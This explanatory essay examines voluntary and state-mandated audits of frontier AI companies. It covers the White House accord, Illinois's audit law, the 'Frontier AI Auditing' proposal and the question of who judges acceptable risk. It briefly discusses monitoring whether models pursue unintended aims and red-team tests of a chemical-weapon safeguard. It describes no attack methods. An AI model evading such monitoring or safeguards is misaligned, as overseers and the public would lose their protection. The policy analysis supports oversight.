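The accord has four "layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess them. Finally, an independent board committee must receive reports from all these people and ensure the company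 fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also describes the measures as voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The signatories accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense.

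Companies' record on such promises is mixed. They made an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and researchers later graded how well they had kept them. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, was 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, which an outside auditor could check.

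The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

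The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. Auditors could use the time to plan, but if they help write the standards, they will later judge their own work.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not establishing who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair.

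| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Six companies that signed |
| First deadline for an auditor | 2028 | December 31, 2026 |
| Subject of the audit | The developer's safety framework and related disclosures | The company's controls, monitoring and detection |
| Auditor's qualifications | Competence, and experience of engaging experts in frontier safety | Undefined |
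| Independence | No mutual financial interest; pay can't depend on results | Required but undefined |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No duty among the four layers |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None announced |

Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if the federal standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits. The accord seems too vague to meet that condition.

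The accord also doesn't specify how many people the internal team needs or what would protect their jobs. Meta kept its privacy review after the FTC's order but dismissed many of the reviewers. A company could do the same with its internal team without violating the accord.

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes much more demanding audits than either scheme. Its many co-authors include academics and METR staff, as well as employees of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is involved in certifying AI agents. More auditing could bring some of their employers more business.

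The proposal would give auditors access to a model's internal workings, details of how the company trained it, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions. Auditors could also interview staff. Their level of access would depend on the purpose of the audit. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or AI software could summarise documents that the company won't share directly. The summaries would help only if the auditors could trust them.

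The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would also cover more kinds of harm than Illinois's. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. The paper recommends examining the whole company as well as individual models, because a model the company uses only internally can still do damage.

Because audits differ in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels that tell readers how much confidence to place in the conclusions:

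| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly concerns a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes less for granted than level 2 | Not yet feasible |
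| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits now available therefore can't rule out that a company has misled its auditors, though a reader who sees only the word "audited" might assume they can.

Audit conclusions can also become outdated within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the paper's proposal, each finding would therefore state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management, review the company again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor faster changes. A yearly audit like Illinois's could easily describe a model that the company has already replaced.

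According to the proposal, an audit team needs deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An organisation that lacks some of these skills can subcontract or join a consortium. Lawyers and accountants could contribute to the governance work. This list of skills seems incomplete for social harms, though, because judging whether a chatbot encourages self-harm takes clinical knowledge and probably accounts from people who have used it.

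### Testing, checking promises and accepting risk

People who disagree about the right mix may have different tasks in mind. Suppose that a company's framework promises that a safeguard will block at least 98% of attempts to get a model's help with a chemical weapon. Testers make 300 attempts, and the safeguard blocks every one. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be

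0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as their attempts were independent of one another and resembled those of real attackers. The quality of the attempts matters as well as the number, so a few hundred clever ones would be stronger evidence than a thousand clumsy ones.

| Task | Question in the example | Who can best answer it |
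|---|---|---|
| Testing capabilities and security | How often does the safeguard fail? | Engineers, security specialists and chemists |
| Checking promises | Did the company properly test the model it released? | Accountants, lawyers and safety inspectors, with engineers' help |
| Judging the remaining risk | Is a failure rate of up to 1% acceptable? | Elected officials or a regulator, advised by experts and the public |

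Testing frontier models requires technical specialists, some of whom already work for the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined these agreements in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements. A non-technical reviewer, such as a caseworker, could suggest misuses that the testers had not considered, but could not run the tests.

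Checking promises is closer to ordinary auditing. An accountant could check whether the 300 tests took place before the release, whether they used the same version of the model, and whether the company left out less favorable results. A lawyer could examine whether the promise covers attempts in every language. A safety inspector could ask employees whether anyone had raised a concern and whether it had reached someone with the power to stop the release. The emails about OpenAI show why it is important to ask this.

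These professions would still need engineers to confirm that the tested and released systems were the same. Without engineers, an audit may include little technical testing, as happened in the first audits under the Digital Services Act, where accounting firms checked transparency figures competently. Neither a technical nor an assurance background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence.

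No test can determine whether the remaining risk, such as a 1% failure rate, is acceptable. If 10,000 people tried to misuse the model, as many as 100 might succeed. A stricter safeguard might prevent that but also refuse to help many chemists with legitimate work. Experts can estimate both effects, but their estimates alone can't determine whether the stricter safeguard is worth adopting.

### Who should speak for the public

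At present, developers largely make this decision themselves. Illinois lets them choose their own thresholds. The accord has a committee of independent directors oversee the controls, but directors usually owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, while other people could suffer most of the damage from a catastrophe.

Other industries have public limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on any member of the public. AI developers can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe nearly that precisely, but a legislature could still decide which failures are unacceptable and how much evidence a company must have before it releases a model.

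Ordinary people could contribute to such a decision without seeing anything secret. They could judge whether to accept a safeguard that up to 100 in 10,000 attempts would defeat, without knowing which words would defeat it. A regulator could put questions like this to a panel that included emergency planners, hospital staff and members of the public, and explain publicly how it had used their advice. The panel would need help with the numbers, and some members might react to the word "weapon" more than to the evidence. These are good reasons to have experts present, but they don't show that the experts should make the decision.

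The federal government has been less open. In August, Forlini reported that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting models before release with only a select group of companies (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Keeping dangerous test questions secret makes sense, but if the framework also contains the standard for acceptable risk, the people who bear that risk can't discuss the standard.

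### When the developer pays

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Illinois's law would not prevent a developer from replacing an auditor that criticized it, as X did in Europe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, and calls for research into other ways of paying AI auditors.

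Another proposal is embedding evaluators, so that outsiders work inside AI companies. Leaders of several AI companies called for this in September 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the idea but set conditions. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluators' organisation or do other significant business with it, and payment should not depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access.

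These conditions would still allow an ordinary fee. Working inside the company could also make evaluators reluctant to offend colleagues they see every day, though it would help them notice problems that never appear in documents. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a shared standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. No single company could easily dismiss a shared tester, but together the companies might persuade it to set low standards.

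Under a public levy, developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering its Act, so lawmakers could extend that fee to pay for state-appointed auditors. Politicians might then pressure the auditors instead, and the state would need officials who could recognise good technical work. Donations avoid both problems but probably can't pay for yearly audits of every large developer.

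### Narrow audits and the harms they leave out

There are good reasons to keep frontier audits narrow and leave them to experts. Few people can do the tests, and checking for minor faults leaves them less time to look for catastrophic ones. Each additional person with access to a dangerous detail could also leak it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency isn't sufficient because many details should remain confidential and require expert judgement. Narrow audits are also easier to compare, as New York's were.

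The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations, each with deep technical expertise, and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This would expose disagreements among experts, but it wouldn't necessarily include anyone harmed by an AI product.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring software, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

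The warning applies to independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. Under some proposals, a certificate would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. If the certificate covered only weapons and cyberattacks, it would be wrong to let the developer use it as a defence against a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot. Protection limited to the risks the organisation had examined would be easier to justify.

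An audit limited to Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk can leave out serious harms. A chatbot that contributed to the deaths of hundreds of people in separate conversations would probably not qualify, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. Nor would a model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants. Other laws may cover these harms, but the yearly auditor would not have to look for them.

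Separate audits by clinicians, employment lawyers and the people affected would make better use of everyone's knowledge than a single audit of every possible harm, since chemical-weapons specialists have no particular insight into hiring. These separate audits would rarely require access to dangerous secrets. Illinois's emergency management agency must send lawmakers a report by January 2029, and every year after that, with any changes it recommends to the state's law, which gives them a way to reconsider the law's scope.
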